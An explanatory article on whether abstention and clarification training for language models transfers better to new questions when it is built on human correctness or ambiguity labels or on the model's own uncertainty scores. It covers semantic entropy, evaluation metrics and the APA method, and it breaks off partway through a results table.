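# Gold-standard labels or a model's own uncertainty: which teaches abstention and clarification that carries over to new questions

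## What the two kinds of training label are

A large language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, choosing each token from a probability distribution computed from the text so far. It will normally answer a question whether or not its training equipped it to answer correctly. Researchers call the fluent but false answers hallucinations. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that these persist partly because most tests penalise admissions of uncertainty, so a model that guesses when unsure scores higher than one that abstains.

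The model can also abstain, which means declining to answer (for example, with "I don't know"), or send a clarification request, which asks the user which reading of the question they mean. "When did London host the Olympics?" has three right answers (1908, 1948 and 2012), and a user who wants one of them is better served by a question than by a guess. *Know Your Limits*, a 2025 survey by Wen, Yao and colleagues, defines abstention as refusal to answer and treats a request for more information as a step that may follow it. *AbstentionBench*, a collection of 20 test datasets by Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), counts clarifying as one form of abstaining. A test that counts both replies as one category cannot show whether a model has learned to ask or only to decline.

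### How fine-tuning teaches a model to hold back

Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller set of examples. To teach abstention, researchers decide whether the model should answer a question, write the reply they want, and fine-tune the model to give that reply.

Tjandra, Razzak and colleagues (2024) give a typical version in *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models to Appropriately Abstain with Semantic Entropy*. They took 2,000 training questions from each of several public datasets and removed any accompanying passage, so that Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, had to answer from memory. For each question they recorded a "standard response", generated at a low temperature (a setting that makes the model pick its most probable tokens almost every time). They then split the questions into an abstain group, where the target reply was "I don't know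 the answer.", and a second group, where the target was the model's own standard response. Training raised the probability of the target reply, token by token. Training for clarification differs only in the target, which becomes a question to the user.

Only the split into piles needs a label. The researcher can take that label from outside the model or compute it from the model's own behaviour, without changing the rest of the recipe.

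### Two different labels called "gold-standard"

Papers use "gold-standard" or "ground-truth" for two kinds of outside label that have little in common.

An ambiguity label describes the question. A human annotator marks whether the question has more than one reading, without regard to any model. Wen and colleagues describe AmbigQA, a 2020 dataset of such questions drawn from real search queries. The London question has the same ambiguity label for every model, weak or strong, current or future. Kirichenko and colleagues use a broader label of the same type, which marks whether abstention is appropriate for each question in their collection. They produced some of the mathematics and science labels by copying solvable problems and deleting context needed to solve them. Their rule for outdated facts is a borderline case, because it counts a question as unanswerable if its answer changed after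 the models' training data ended.

A correctness label marks one model's answer as right or wrong. Assigning it requires a reference answer and a person or program to compare the two. The label for the same question can differ between models, and it goes out of date once the model changes. The comparison also adds noise. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (Kossen, Han and colleagues, 2024) graded short answers by word overlap with the reference and used GPT-4 to grade sentence-length ones. Correctness labels can also be fractions. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) sampled many answers to each question and used the fraction that were right, so a question answered correctly in seven of ten samples scores 0.7.

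The two labels can lead to opposite training targets for the same question. Suppose a model answers "2012" to the London question, and the reference answer is also 2012. The correctness label is "right", so the model trains on "2012", whereas the ambiguity label is "ambiguous", which would have it train on "Which of the three Games do you mean?" The reverse happens with a clear but obscure question, such as what the protein STARD10 does. No annotator would call it ambiguous, but a model that invents a function for the protein gets the label "wrong". So a finding about how well gold-standard labels transfer means little unless we know which label the experiment used.

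### Scores computed from the model itself

Scoring a model's own uncertainty requires no reference answer or annotator. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph* (Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues) catalogues about thirty such scores. Some require the model's token probabilities, while others need only its text. The extra computation ranges from almost none to generating many additional samples. Four scores matter most for training labels.

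**Mean log-probability** is the average of the logarithms of the probabilities the model assigns to each token of its answer, given the tokens before it, or (1/N) Σ log p(token) for an answer of N tokens. An answer of three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 has a joint probability of 0.36 and a mean log-probability of −0.34. Researchers average because joint probability shrinks with every added token, which would make long answers look uncertain merely for being long. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, note that the averaging works in practice but has little theoretical justification. Vashurin and colleagues find that scores of this family that need little computation often perform about as well as scores that need more.

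To compute **entropy over sampled strings**, the researcher asks the model the same question M times at a higher temperature and counts how often each distinct string comes back. The entropy is −Σ (c/M) log(c/M), where c is the count for a string and the sum runs over all distinct strings. It is zero when every sample is identical and grows as the samples vary more. But "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as different strings, so a model that varies only its wording looks unsure of its facts.

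*Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) introduced **semantic entropy** to remove that weakness. The method samples several answers, groups those that mean the same thing, and takes the entropy over the groups. Two answers share a group if a separate language model judges that each entails the other in the context of the question. In one of the paper's examples, a model gives "Paris" probability 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4 and "London" 0.1. The entropy over the strings is 0.94, and it falls to 0.33 when the two Paris answers are merged.

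A simpler variant ignores the probabilities and only counts samples. Suppose ten sampled answers fall into groups of 6, 3 and 1. The semantic entropy is

−(0.6 log 0.6 + 0.3 log 0.3 + 0.1 log 0.1) = 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 ≈ 0.90 nats

Semantic entropy is measured here in nats, the unit of entropy under natural logarithms. Ten identical samples form one group with share 1, and since log 1 = 0, the entropy is 0. The maximum for ten samples is log 10, about 2.30 nats, reached when no two agree in meaning. If all ten answers use different words but mean the same thing, entropy over strings is at that maximum while semantic entropy is 0.

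The grouping step can go wrong. When Kuhn and colleagues checked 300 generations by hand, their entailment model had judged equivalence correctly 92.7% of the time on one dataset and 95.5% on another. Farquhar and colleagues describe a typical error. Asked when a British broadcaster launched its digital service, a model sometimes gave the full date and sometimes only the year. The method put these answers into separate groups and wrongly flagged the model as uncertain.

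One measure of a model's uncertainty is its own estimate that its answer is true. Kadavath and colleagues (2022) show the model a question and its proposed answer, ask whether the answer is true, and record the probability of "True". They call this P(True), and it works better if the prompt also shows several of the model's other sampled answers. Whether P(True) is free of correctness labels depends on the prompt. Farquhar and colleagues used correctness labels in theirs, which included up to 20 example questions with answers marked right or wrong. The 2022 paper also describes P(IK), for "I know", which estimates whether the model will get a question right before it has produced an answer. Kadavath and colleagues trained P(IK) on correctness labels.

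None of these scores distinguishes between reasons for uncertainty. A model's sampled answers may differ because it lacks the fact or because the question has several readings, and Farquhar and colleagues state that they do not try to tell these apart. Researchers studying ambiguous questions therefore use an additional score, information gain, to measure ambiguity specifically.

### Where correctness labels and self-assessment differ

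To turn a score into a training label, the researcher picks a threshold and calls everything beyond it uncertain. Each question the model has answered then falls into one of four categories.

| | Model is certain | Model is uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| **Answer is right** | Both sources: train on the answer | *Lucky guess.* Correctness label: train on the answer. Self-assessment: train on "I don't know" |
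| **Answer is wrong** | *Confident error.* Correctness label: train on "I don't know". Self-assessment: train on the wrong answer | Both sources: train on "I don't know" |

In the recipe of Tjandra and colleagues, a question with low semantic entropy keeps the model's standard response as its training target, whether or not that response is true. Self-assessment therefore trains the model to repeat its confident errors, which are in the lower left cell. Correctness labels have the opposite fault in the upper right cell, where they reward lucky guesses, much like the grading that Kalai and colleagues criticise.

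Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, looked for confident errors under deliberately strict conditions. They selected questions that a model repeatedly answered correctly, asked them again inside a slightly different prompt, such as a message from a child with a school project, and collected the new wrong answers. Between 10% and 40% of these errors lay above the certainty threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Fine-tuning a model to follow instructions made it more confident in its errors. About a fifth of the base Mistral model's errors had a first-token probability of 0.5 or more, while about a fifth of the instruction-tuned version's errors had a probability of 0.9 or more. The confident errors also recurred across prompts more often than chance would predict. For one Llama model, the sets of confident errors from two quite different prompts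 overlapped by 27%, compared with under 4% for random sets of errors of the same size.

*HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025), a wider follow-up, puts the share at 9% to 43%. Both ranges cover only errors on questions that the model can answer under plain prompting. They exclude errors that a model makes with certainty because it learned a falsehood in training, so neither measures the whole cell. The models in both papers were also fairly small and dated from 2024 or earlier. Farquhar and colleagues claim to detect only what they call confabulations, wrong answers that change with the random seed, and say that their method does not help when a model is systematically wrong. Drawing more samples would not help the method detect those systematic errors.

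The upper right cell also contains cases, though "lucky" is sometimes the wrong word for them. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* reports many right answers with low certainty on questions that the model reliably gets right under a plain prompt, so a model can have low certainty about something it has learned well.

### Four ways a test question can be new

Out-of-distribution questions come from a different dataset, subject or kind of question than the training examples. The phrase covers changes of very unequal size.

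The mildest change is to new entities, where the test questions are of the same sort but concern people and places that the training set never mentioned. Even an ordinary random split of one dataset involves some of this. A new dataset is a bigger change. TriviaQA consists of quiz questions and Natural Questions consists of queries typed into Google, so they differ in wording and in the share of questions a given model gets right. A new subject is a further step, for instance from general trivia to the life-science questions of BioASQ or to arithmetic word problems.

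The last change concerns the reason for not answering, and it is of a different type. Kirichenko and colleagues sort their questions under six reasons:

- nobody knows the answer;
- the question rests on a false premise;
- the answer may have changed since training;
- the answer depends on personal opinion;
- the context lacks a needed detail (a dog's prednisone dose at 5 mg per kilogram, with no weight given);
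- the user's intent is unclear.

A model trained to abstain on obscure facts has not been trained to spot false premises. Evidence from untuned models suggests that these skills are separate. The models that Kirichenko and colleagues tested, mostly from 2024, abstained almost perfectly on one set of questions with unknown answers and hardly ever on a set of medical cases with missing details.

*Answering the Wrong Question* (2026) treats these failures as cases where the model answers a different question from the one the user asked, silently filling in a missing detail or taking a false premise as fact. If that is right, the model may fill the gap the same way in every sample, and a self-assessed score based on entropy would then miss the error. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) tests models on 500 questions from a school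 mathematics benchmark, where the unanswerable ones lack needed information, and on 500 from *AbstentionBench*, which mix the reasons for abstaining in roughly equal parts. An average over such a mix can hide the fact that a model handles one reason well and the others badly.

*Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts* (Liang, Peng and Sun, 2024) uses the term covariate shift when the inputs change but the right output is still one the system can give, and label shift when it is not. New entities, datasets and subjects are covariate shifts. A new reason for not answering can amount to a label shift, since a model that has only practised saying "I don't know the answer" has not learned to correct a premise.

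### How to measure whether abstention works

In a hypothetical example, a model answers ten questions, six right and four wrong. When the questions are sorted from lowest to highest semantic entropy, the answers are right, right, right, wrong, right, right, wrong, right, wrong, wrong.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a score ranks a random wrong answer as riskier than a random right one. This example has 4 × 6 = 24 pairs of a wrong and a right answer. The wrong answer in fourth place is scored as riskier than three right ones, the one in seventh place as riskier than five, and the last two as riskier than all six. The score therefore ranks 20 of the 24 pairs correctly, an AUROC of 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5. Farquhar and colleagues report an average AUROC of 0.790 for semantic entropy over 30 combinations of model and task, compared with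 0.691 for plain entropy and 0.698 for P(True).

Coverage is the share of questions the model answers instead of abstaining, and selective risk is the share of wrong answers among those. Each threshold on the score gives one pair of values:

| Questions answered | Coverage | Wrong answers | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 30% | 0 | 0% |
| 4 | 40% | 1 | 25% |
| 6 | 60% | 1 | 17% |
| 8 | 80% | 2 | 25% |
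| 10 | 100% | 4 | 40% |

Plotting these pairs for every threshold gives the risk-coverage curve, and a lower curve is better. Risk jumps at 40% coverage because the fourth most confident answer is wrong, and a user who wants very low risk has to give up most of the coverage to avoid that error. The area under the curve summarizes it in one number. Here, selective risk averaged over all ten thresholds is 0.19. It would be 0.11 if the six right answers were ranked first.

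AUROC depends only on the order of the uncertainty scores, so it doesn't change if they all drift upward on a new subject but still rank answers well. Such a drift may occur, and a threshold fixed on the old data would then make the model abstain on nearly everything. A fine-tuned model has its threshold built in, so it yields a single point of coverage and selective risk instead of a curve. Two models with different coverage are hard to compare on risk alone, so Tjandra and colleagues combined both quantities into one number, the accuracy-engagement distance.

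Ambiguous questions need other measures because a single reference answer is no longer enough to determine what is right. The usual two are recall, the share of questions calling for abstention on which the model abstains, and precision, the share of its abstentions that are correct. If the model should abstain on 20 of 100 questions and abstains on 25, 15 of them correctly, its recall is 75% and its precision is 60%.

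### What a decisive comparison needs

A clean way to test which label source transfers better is to train the same model on the same questions with the same recipe, changing only the source of the label, and then test both versions on shifted questions. Liang and colleagues similarly argue that comparisons between confidence scores should keep the underlying predictor fixed, and point out that earlier work often ignored this requirement. Kossen and colleagues come close to this design with probes, small classifiers trained on a model's internal activations. They kept the activations and the type of classifier constant and changed only the target, from correctness to semantic entropy. They also split semantic entropy into "high" and "low" so that both probes faced a yes-or-no problem.

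Fine-tuning makes the two kinds of label harder to compare, because the label source also determines how many training examples have "I don't know" as the target answer. If a model gets 30% of the training questions wrong, correctness labels mark 30% for abstention, while a rule that selects the more uncertain half marks 50%. The model trained on the uncertainty labels will probably abstain more often on any new dataset and so appear more careful, regardless of what it learned about its own limits. The comparison should either use equal shares of abstention examples or cover a range of thresholds.

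The way Tjandra and colleagues chose thresholds also makes their main comparison uneven. They trained with nine thresholds for each entropy score and kept the one that did best on validation questions, which they graded against reference answers. The method that split questions by correctness had no threshold to tune, so it had one attempt where each entropy score had nine. Choosing among the nine also used correctness labels, although the entropy methods are supposed to be label-free. The paper also compares the methods across all thresholds, which is the better guide on this point.

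Ambiguity labels are harder to compare with a model's self-assessment, because the two can differ in what they teach as well as in where they come from. A fair test would use the same clarification requests as training targets for both models, vary only which questions are paired with them, and grade both models on new questions that annotators had marked for ambiguity. The test should also report how many training questions the two sources label differently. If they agree on nine questions in ten, the two models will have trained on nearly the same data, and similar results on a new subject would be unsurprising.

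## Theoretical reasons for expecting either label to transfer better

The theoretical arguments are easiest to state for two probes trained on the same activations, one to predict correctness labels and the other to predict a self-assessed score such as semantic entropy. The arguments are about which probe will better predict the model's errors on a new dataset. They apply more loosely to fine-tuning, where the model itself is the predictor and its only output is the choice between answering and abstaining.

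### Reasons to expect self-assessment to transfer

A question's semantic entropy depends only on the question and the model's weights, once a researcher has fixed a way to judge which answers mean the same, whereas an answer's correctness also depends on the world. Kossen and colleagues therefore argue that a model's activations should encode semantic entropy, and that a probe should extract it more easily than truthfulness, whose labels come from outside the model and may be noisy. On familiar data, their probes predicted semantic entropy better than they predicted correctness.

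*Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) gives part of this argument a formal basis. It divides a model's computation into four stages: the updates that each component writes, the hidden state (the running sum of those updates, which passes from layer to layer), the probabilities over the next token, and the distribution over meanings of the finished answers. Each stage determines the next, and each step discards some information. The hidden states therefore determine the semantic entropy, but correctness also depends on the facts. The paper limits this result to what information is available. A hidden state can still contain information in a form that a small probe cannot use.

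A predictor trained on correctness labels may also learn shortcuts that fail on new questions. Suppose a model gets 80% of the biology questions in a training set wrong, but only 20% of the film questions. A predictor that learns only to recognise biology will do well on held-out questions from that dataset. On a school biology quiz where the model gets 10% wrong, it will still assign every question a risk of 80%. Kossen and colleagues suggest that such shortcuts may be one reason correctness probes transfer badly. They speculate that a probe trained on semantic entropy may learn something more general, such as the model's failure to retrieve the relevant facts.

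But predictors trained on uncertainty scores can learn shortcuts too. A model that does badly on biology will often be unsure about it, so a predictor trained on semantic entropy can learn the same rule. Kossen and colleagues found a likely case in BioASQ, which contains many yes-no questions. These tend to have low semantic entropy because few meanings are possible. Recognising them was probably enough to predict the entropy of Llama-2-7B's answers well, though this cue has little to do with what the model knows. The dataset-cue argument therefore favours self-assessment only if such cues distort correctness labels more than they distort uncertainty scores, which is an empirical question.

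Noise in correctness labels seems to be a weaker argument. An, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Purging the Gray Zone*, argue that lucky guesses and formatting failures produce labels that teach the model a contradictory boundary between questions to answer and questions to refuse. They show that the hidden states of "known" and "unknown" questions overlap heavily near that boundary. But purely random noise mostly averages out. If a grader flips 10% of labels at random, a question with a true error rate of 20% is labelled "wrong" 26% of the time (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8), and one with an error rate of 60% is labelled "wrong" 58% of the time. The noise doesn't change which question is labelled "wrong" more often, so the predictor needs more data but can still learn which one is riskier.

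Systematic grading faults do more damage. If a grader tends to mark long answers wrong, the predictor learns to rate long answers as risky. Researchers can still clean the correctness labels instead of replacing them. For example, An and colleagues train a probe on correctness labels and fine-tune on only the quarter of questions farthest from the probe's decision boundary.

An accurate label can also contradict what the model has learned. *Aligning Language Models to Explicitly Handle Ambiguity* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a question about a "national championship". A model that has learned about national championships in both tennis and golf may register the question as ambiguous, while a model that has learned about only one may process it like any clear question. The annotator labels the question "ambiguous" for both. To fit that label, the less informed model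 has to learn to ignore its own state and request clarification based on something else, perhaps phrasing common among the ambiguous training questions. Kim and colleagues instead select questions by information gain, the drop in the model's average token entropy when it rewrites a question with added detail.

This argument has a limit, because the user's needs don't depend on the model's knowledge. Someone who meant the golf championship gains nothing from an answer about tennis, even if golf never appeared in the model's training data. The ambiguity label correctly marks the question as needing clarification, although the model may have no internal signal that the question is ambiguous.

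### Errors that self-assessment cannot detect

Suppose a new president takes office tomorrow. A model trained last year will still give the old president's name, with the same token probabilities and semantic entropy. That answer, correct today, will then be wrong, but any score computed from the model alone will be the same because the model hasn't changed. *Position: Uncertainty Quantification in LLMs is Just Unsupervised Clustering* argues more generally that most current uncertainty methods measure how consistent a model's outputs are with each other, and therefore miss stable wrong answers. Correctness labels mark such answers for abstention.

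However, correctness labels exist only during training. On a new question, a predictor trained on them has the same input as one trained on the model's own uncertainty, namely the model's activations, which do not change when a new president takes office. The predictor can only apply regularities it learned in training, for example that answers naming a current office-holder are often out of date, or that a certain pattern of activations tends to accompany learned falsehoods. These regularities help on new questions only if they still hold there. A rule about office-holders is useless for chemistry and harmful on a history quiz where the model knows the names well.

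Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues prove that if two hidden states lead to the same distribution over meanings but differ in whether the answer is right, no score computed from meanings can separate them, though a predictor that reads the hidden state might. In their example, a small Qwen model's sampled answers to a mathematics question agree on a wrong result, although its hidden state lies near a direction associated with uncertainty. A probe trained on semantic entropy also reads the hidden state, but the more closely it matches semantic entropy, the more of this extra signal it loses.

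Their experiments suggest that the extra signal is real but small. They trained probes on correctness labels, using either features of the sampled meanings alone or those features plus token probabilities and hidden states. On TriviaQA, the additions raised AUROC from 0.871 to 0.908 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and from 0.882 to 0.899 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The hidden states helped most on confident errors, but every probe performed worse as the model's confidence rose, so the most confident errors remained the hardest to catch. These tests measured the signal within each dataset, so the gain may not carry over to another.

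### Ambiguous questions that look certain

A model's uncertainty can also miss ambiguity when the model settles on the same reading in every sample. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) reports this pattern for Gemma-3-12b-Instruct, whose uncertainty was lower on ambiguous questions than on questions it answered wrongly. The opposite problem occurs on clear questions with several right answers, such as a request to name a noble gas. The samples vary, which raises uncertainty even though every answer may be correct.

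Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, found that uncertainty scores that work well on unambiguous questions perform almost randomly on ambiguous ones. Outside labels can supply some of the information these scores lack. In *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026), information about ambiguity improved the prediction of errors from uncertainty for every model, dataset and uncertainty score tested. But the method needs ambiguity labels for training, which may not exist in a new domain.

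Self-assessment by other means may still work. *Why Don't You Know?* also reports that some models reveal the ambiguity better when they state their uncertainty in words, so a model may contain the relevant information without it affecting the spread of its answers. Information gain is another attempt to detect that information.

### An inequality for comparing the two

The arguments so far concern separate quantities, and a short inequality puts them on one scale. For each new question, let c be the true error rate, meaning the share of the model's sampled answers that are wrong. Let u be the model's uncertainty, scaled to run from 0 to 1 (semantic entropy divided by its maximum, for instance). Let f_u be the output of the predictor trained on u, and f_c the output of the predictor trained on c. E stands for the average over the new questions. Since the distance from f_u to c cannot exceed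 the distance from f_u to u plus the distance from u to c,

E|f_u − c| ≤ E|f_u − u| + E|u − c|

The left side is the average distance between the uncertainty-trained predictor and the true error rate. On the right, E|f_u − u| is the tracking error, or how badly the predictor reproduces the model's uncertainty on the new questions. E|u − c| is the mismatch between the model's uncertainty and its errors, which better training of the predictor cannot reduce. If the tracking error and mismatch add up to less than E|f_c − c|, the average error of the correctness-trained predictor, then the uncertainty-trained predictor must have the lower average error.

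The model-internal argument is that the tracking error, E|f_c − c|, stays small on new questions. The dataset-cue argument is that this error grows, and the confident-error argument is that the mismatch is large.

The numbers in the following example are invented. Each shift has four equal-sized groups of questions, and every question in a group has the same values. The two shifts differ only in the last group, where the model makes many errors. It is unsure of those answers in shift A and confident in them in shift B.

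| Group | c | f_c | u, shift A | f_u, shift A | u, shift B | f_u, shift B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The correctness-trained predictor has drifted towards the middle and has an average error of (0.3 + 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.4)/4 = 0.25 in both shifts. In shift A, the tracking error and the mismatch are both 0.075. Their sum, 0.15, is below 0.25, so self-assessment is certain to win. In shift B, the tracking error is only 0.05, but the confident errors in group 4 raise the mismatch to 0.25. The sum is now 0.30, which is above 0.25, so self-assessment is no longer certain to win. It loses, with an actual average error of 0.30.

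The condition is sufficient but not necessary. Suppose the uncertainty-trained predictor in shift B gives 0.5 for group 4 instead of 0.1. It then tracks the model's uncertainty much less closely, so the tracking error rises to 0.15 and the sum to 0.40. Yet its actual average error falls to 0.20, and it beats the correctness-trained predictor, because departing from the model's misplaced confidence partly cancels the mismatch.

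The inequality also does not directly limit how well a predictor ranks questions. A predictor that overstates every error rate by 0.2 has an average error of 0.2 but still ranks the questions perfectly.

### Formal results and their assumptions

The size of the mismatch depends on the model. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) offer a theory of when a model's uncertainty matches its errors without training for that purpose. They group sampled answers by meaning, as is done for semantic entropy, but use the share of answers in the largest group as the model's confidence. They call a model semantically calibrated if this confidence matches its accuracy, so that the largest group is right on 70% of the questions where confidence is 70%.

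They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no adjustment based only on its confidence would lower its cross-entropy loss, the standard objective in pretraining. For example, if a model is right on only 60% of the questions where its confidence is 70%, taking some probability away from its leading answer on those questions would lower the loss, so training should already have made that adjustment.

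Nakkiran and colleagues acknowledge that the remaining steps are heuristic. They assume that pretraining removes any miscalibration that is easy to remove, and that it is easy to remove when the model can predict the distribution of its own answers from the question alone. Their prediction therefore applies to models trained with cross-entropy loss, on questions like those in their training data, when the models can anticipate their own answers. In more than 650 experiments, nearly all base models (those with pretraining only) were well calibrated when they answered without step-by-step reasoning, but many instruction-tuned models were overconfident. In one family of Mistral models, supervised fine-tuning left calibration largely intact, but later training on preferences between answers damaged it significantly. Step-by-step reasoning also broke calibration on mathematics problems. These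 results matter for abstention training because it often starts from instruction-tuned models, as in the experiments of Tjandra and colleagues.

For calibration, the relevant distribution is the pretraining data, which covers far more than any abstention training set. A biology quiz can differ from the 2,000 trivia questions used to train a predictor and still resemble the underlying language model's pretraining data. Under such a shift, the mismatch might stay stable while the regularities learned from correctness labels stop holding. This is probably the best theoretical reason to expect self-assessment to transfer, but it is an inference. Nakkiran and colleagues assume without proving that the condition on the loss holds for each evaluation dataset separately.

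Their theory also connects the two quantities on the right of the inequality. A model that can predict its own answer distribution from the question has much of what a predictor needs to keep the tracking error small. Nakkiran and colleagues trained small add-on modules to make that prediction on school mathematics problems, and the Qwen models that learned to do so more easily were also better calibrated.

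Even perfect calibration leaves some mismatch. Suppose a calibrated model has 70% confidence in its leading answer on a set of questions that each have one right answer, and u = 0.3. The leading answer is right on 70% of the questions, where the true error rate is also 0.3. It is wrong on the other 30%, where the true error rate is at least 0.7 and so exceeds u by at least 0.4. The mismatch over all these questions is therefore at least 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12.

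Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) give a formal argument for outside labels in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*. In their setting, a detector must decide whether a model can produce any statement outside an unknown set of all true statements. The detector can check whether the model can produce a given statement, and it receives true statements one at a time. They prove that detection from true statements alone is exactly as hard as identifying the whole set of truths from them, which is impossible for most collections of candidate sets.

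For example, suppose the true statements are either all the whole numbers or only those up to some limit, and the model can produce any number. A detector that has seen only true statements, 1 to 1,000, can't tell whether 1,001 is false or just hasn't come up yet. If it also sees false statements labeled as false, it will eventually see 1,001 labeled true or false. Karbasi and colleagues prove that with such labels, detection is possible for every countable collection.

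This supports the view that correct text alone cannot teach a detector to recognise errors, but it does little to settle the choice between correctness labels and self-assessment. The model in the theorem is a set of statements with no probabilities, so the detector has no uncertainty score to use. The setting has no prompts, the labels contain no mistakes, computation is unlimited, and the detector only has to be right eventually. The labelled examples eventually cover every possible statement, so there is no shift from training questions to unfamiliar ones.

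### Predictions that experiments can test

If dataset cues are the main weakness of correctness labels, predictors trained on these labels should do at least as well on familiar questions as those trained on the model's own uncertainty, but worse on unfamiliar ones. Training on several datasets at once should narrow the gap, because a cue such as "biology is hard" will be wrong for some of them. If label noise is the main weakness, the gap should already appear on familiar questions and shrink when researchers clean the labels.

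If the confident-error argument is right, correctness labels should instead transfer better than uncertainty labels on test sets full of popular misconceptions or outdated facts, provided the training questions included the same kind of error and those errors produced a similar pattern in the model's activations. Without such a pattern, neither label should help much.

The calibration theory predicts that self-assessment will do better with labels computed from base models, or from models with only supervised fine-tuning, than from models trained on preferences or rewards. Self-assessment should also do worse when the model reasons step by step before answering, at least in mathematics.

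A model trained on the spread of its own answers should rarely ask for clarification on an ambiguous question if it habitually settles on one reading. Information gain should do better, but only when the model knows more than one reading. If contradictory labels harm transfer, ambiguity labels should harm it most in models that know the fewest readings. Researchers could test this by training a weak and a strong model on the same ambiguity labels and comparing how much each one's performance drops on a new dataset.

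## Fine-tuning experiments on ambiguous questions

Kim and colleagues are the source of the claim that a model's own uncertainty teaches it to handle ambiguity better than human labels do. In 2024 they published a method called Alignment with Perceived Ambiguity (APA), which they write "excels beyond training with gold-standard labels, especially in out-of-distribution scenarios" (gold-standard labels here means ambiguity labels). Their results support the claim that APA transfers better than training on all the human labels. The results are weaker evidence that self-assessment is the reason, because APA also uses human labels and differs from the gold-label baseline in several other ways.

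### How the method builds its training set

The training questions come from AmbigQA. Human annotators marked each of its 10,036 training questions as ambiguous or clear. They gave reference answers for the clear questions and wrote out the separate readings of the ambiguous ones.

In the first of APA's four stages, the untuned model replies to every question, and the researchers sort the questions into "correct" and "incorrect" groups. A clear question counts as correct if the model's answer matches the reference, and an ambiguous question counts as correct only if the model asked for clarification. Untuned models almost never ask (under a plain prompt, all three models in the study scored zero for detecting ambiguity on every test set), so the incorrect group probably contains nearly all the ambiguous questions, plus the clear ones the model got wrong.

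In the second stage, the model rewrites each question in the incorrect pile, adding detail to narrow it to one reading. The researchers then compute the information gain:

information gain = H(question) − H(rewrite), where H(text) = −(1/N) Σᵢ Σᵥ pᵢ(v) log pᵢ(v)

Here pᵢ(v) is the probability that the model gives to token v at position i, given the tokens before it, and N is the number of tokens. H is therefore the average entropy of the model's predictions as it reads the text. Unlike semantic entropy, which is computed from answers, information gain depends only on how predictable the question's wording is. The reasoning is that if a question leaves something out and the model knows enough to fill the gap, the fuller version should be easier to predict.

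The third stage attaches a clarification request to each question with a gain above 0.1. One version of APA uses stock phrases such as "Can you clarify your question?" In the other version, the model writes a request based on the question and its rewrite. These requests sometimes address the wrong ambiguity. For a question about where *The Old Man and the Sea* was published, the rewrite added "in the usa", but the request was about which book the title referred to.

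The last stage fine-tunes the model on equal numbers of questions it should ask the user to clarify and questions it should answer. The questions it should answer come from those it answered correctly.

In one of the paper's examples, Llama 2 7B rewrote "How many jury members in a criminal trial?" as "How many jury members are required in a criminal trial in the united states?" The entropies below are invented, and each word counts as one token.

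| | Positions 1–5 | Remaining positions | Total | Words | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | 4.0, 1.5, 5.0, 1.0, 2.5 | 1.5, 2.0, 0.5 | 18.0 | 8 | 2.25 |
| Rewrite | 4.0, 1.5, 5.0, 1.0, 2.5 | 1.5, 1.0, 1.0, 1.5, 0.4, 1.6, 0.9, 1.0, 0.1 | 23.0 | 14 | 1.64 |

The first five entropies are the same because the two texts share their first four words, and the entropy at each position depends only on the words before it. The gain is 2.25 − 1.64 = 0.61, well above the threshold, so the model is trained to ask for clarification. If the rewrite's average entropy had been 2.20, the gain would have been 0.05 and the question would not have been used in training at all.

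APA's training set thus depends heavily on human labels. The model learns to answer only questions that annotators called clear and that it answered correctly according to the reference. The same labels define the pool of questions it may learn to query, which is then filtered by information gain. The final training set has only 3,088 examples for Llama 2 7B and 1,382 for Mistral 7B, but building it requires labels for all 10,036 questions.

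### Results on new datasets

Kim and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 13B and Mistral 7B on AmbigQA and tested them on five other datasets. Two of these come from SituatedQA, which Michael Zhang and Eunsol Choi released in 2021. Its questions have answers that depend on place (the Geo set) or time (the Temp set). One Geo question is "When did the revolution begin?" Before training, Llama 2 7B answered 1917, Mistral answered 1789 and Llama 2 13B answered 1775, so each answer assumed a different revolution without noting the ambiguity.

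The researchers made the other three sets by having GPT-4o turn clear questions from existing quiz datasets into vague ones. Human annotators then checked the results. For example, "Who wrote the 19th century novel 'Anna Karenina'?" became "Who wrote a 19th century novel?"

The main measure is ambiguity F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall for clarification requests. The baseline trained on all 10,036 ambiguity labels.

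| Model | Training | Situated-QA Geo | Situated-QA Temp | Ambig-TriviaQA | Ambig-WebQuestions | Ambig-FreebaseQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | All gold labels | 41.45 | 36.92 | 71.25 | 73.84 | 80.34 |
| | APA, stock requests | 41.86 | 39.63 | 75.50 | 77.07 | 84.19 |
| | APA, written requests | 43.10 | 41.89 | 75.74 | 76.64 | 84.90 |
| Mistral 7B | All gold labels | 41.28 | 33.72 | 76.38 | 74.72 | 84.67 |
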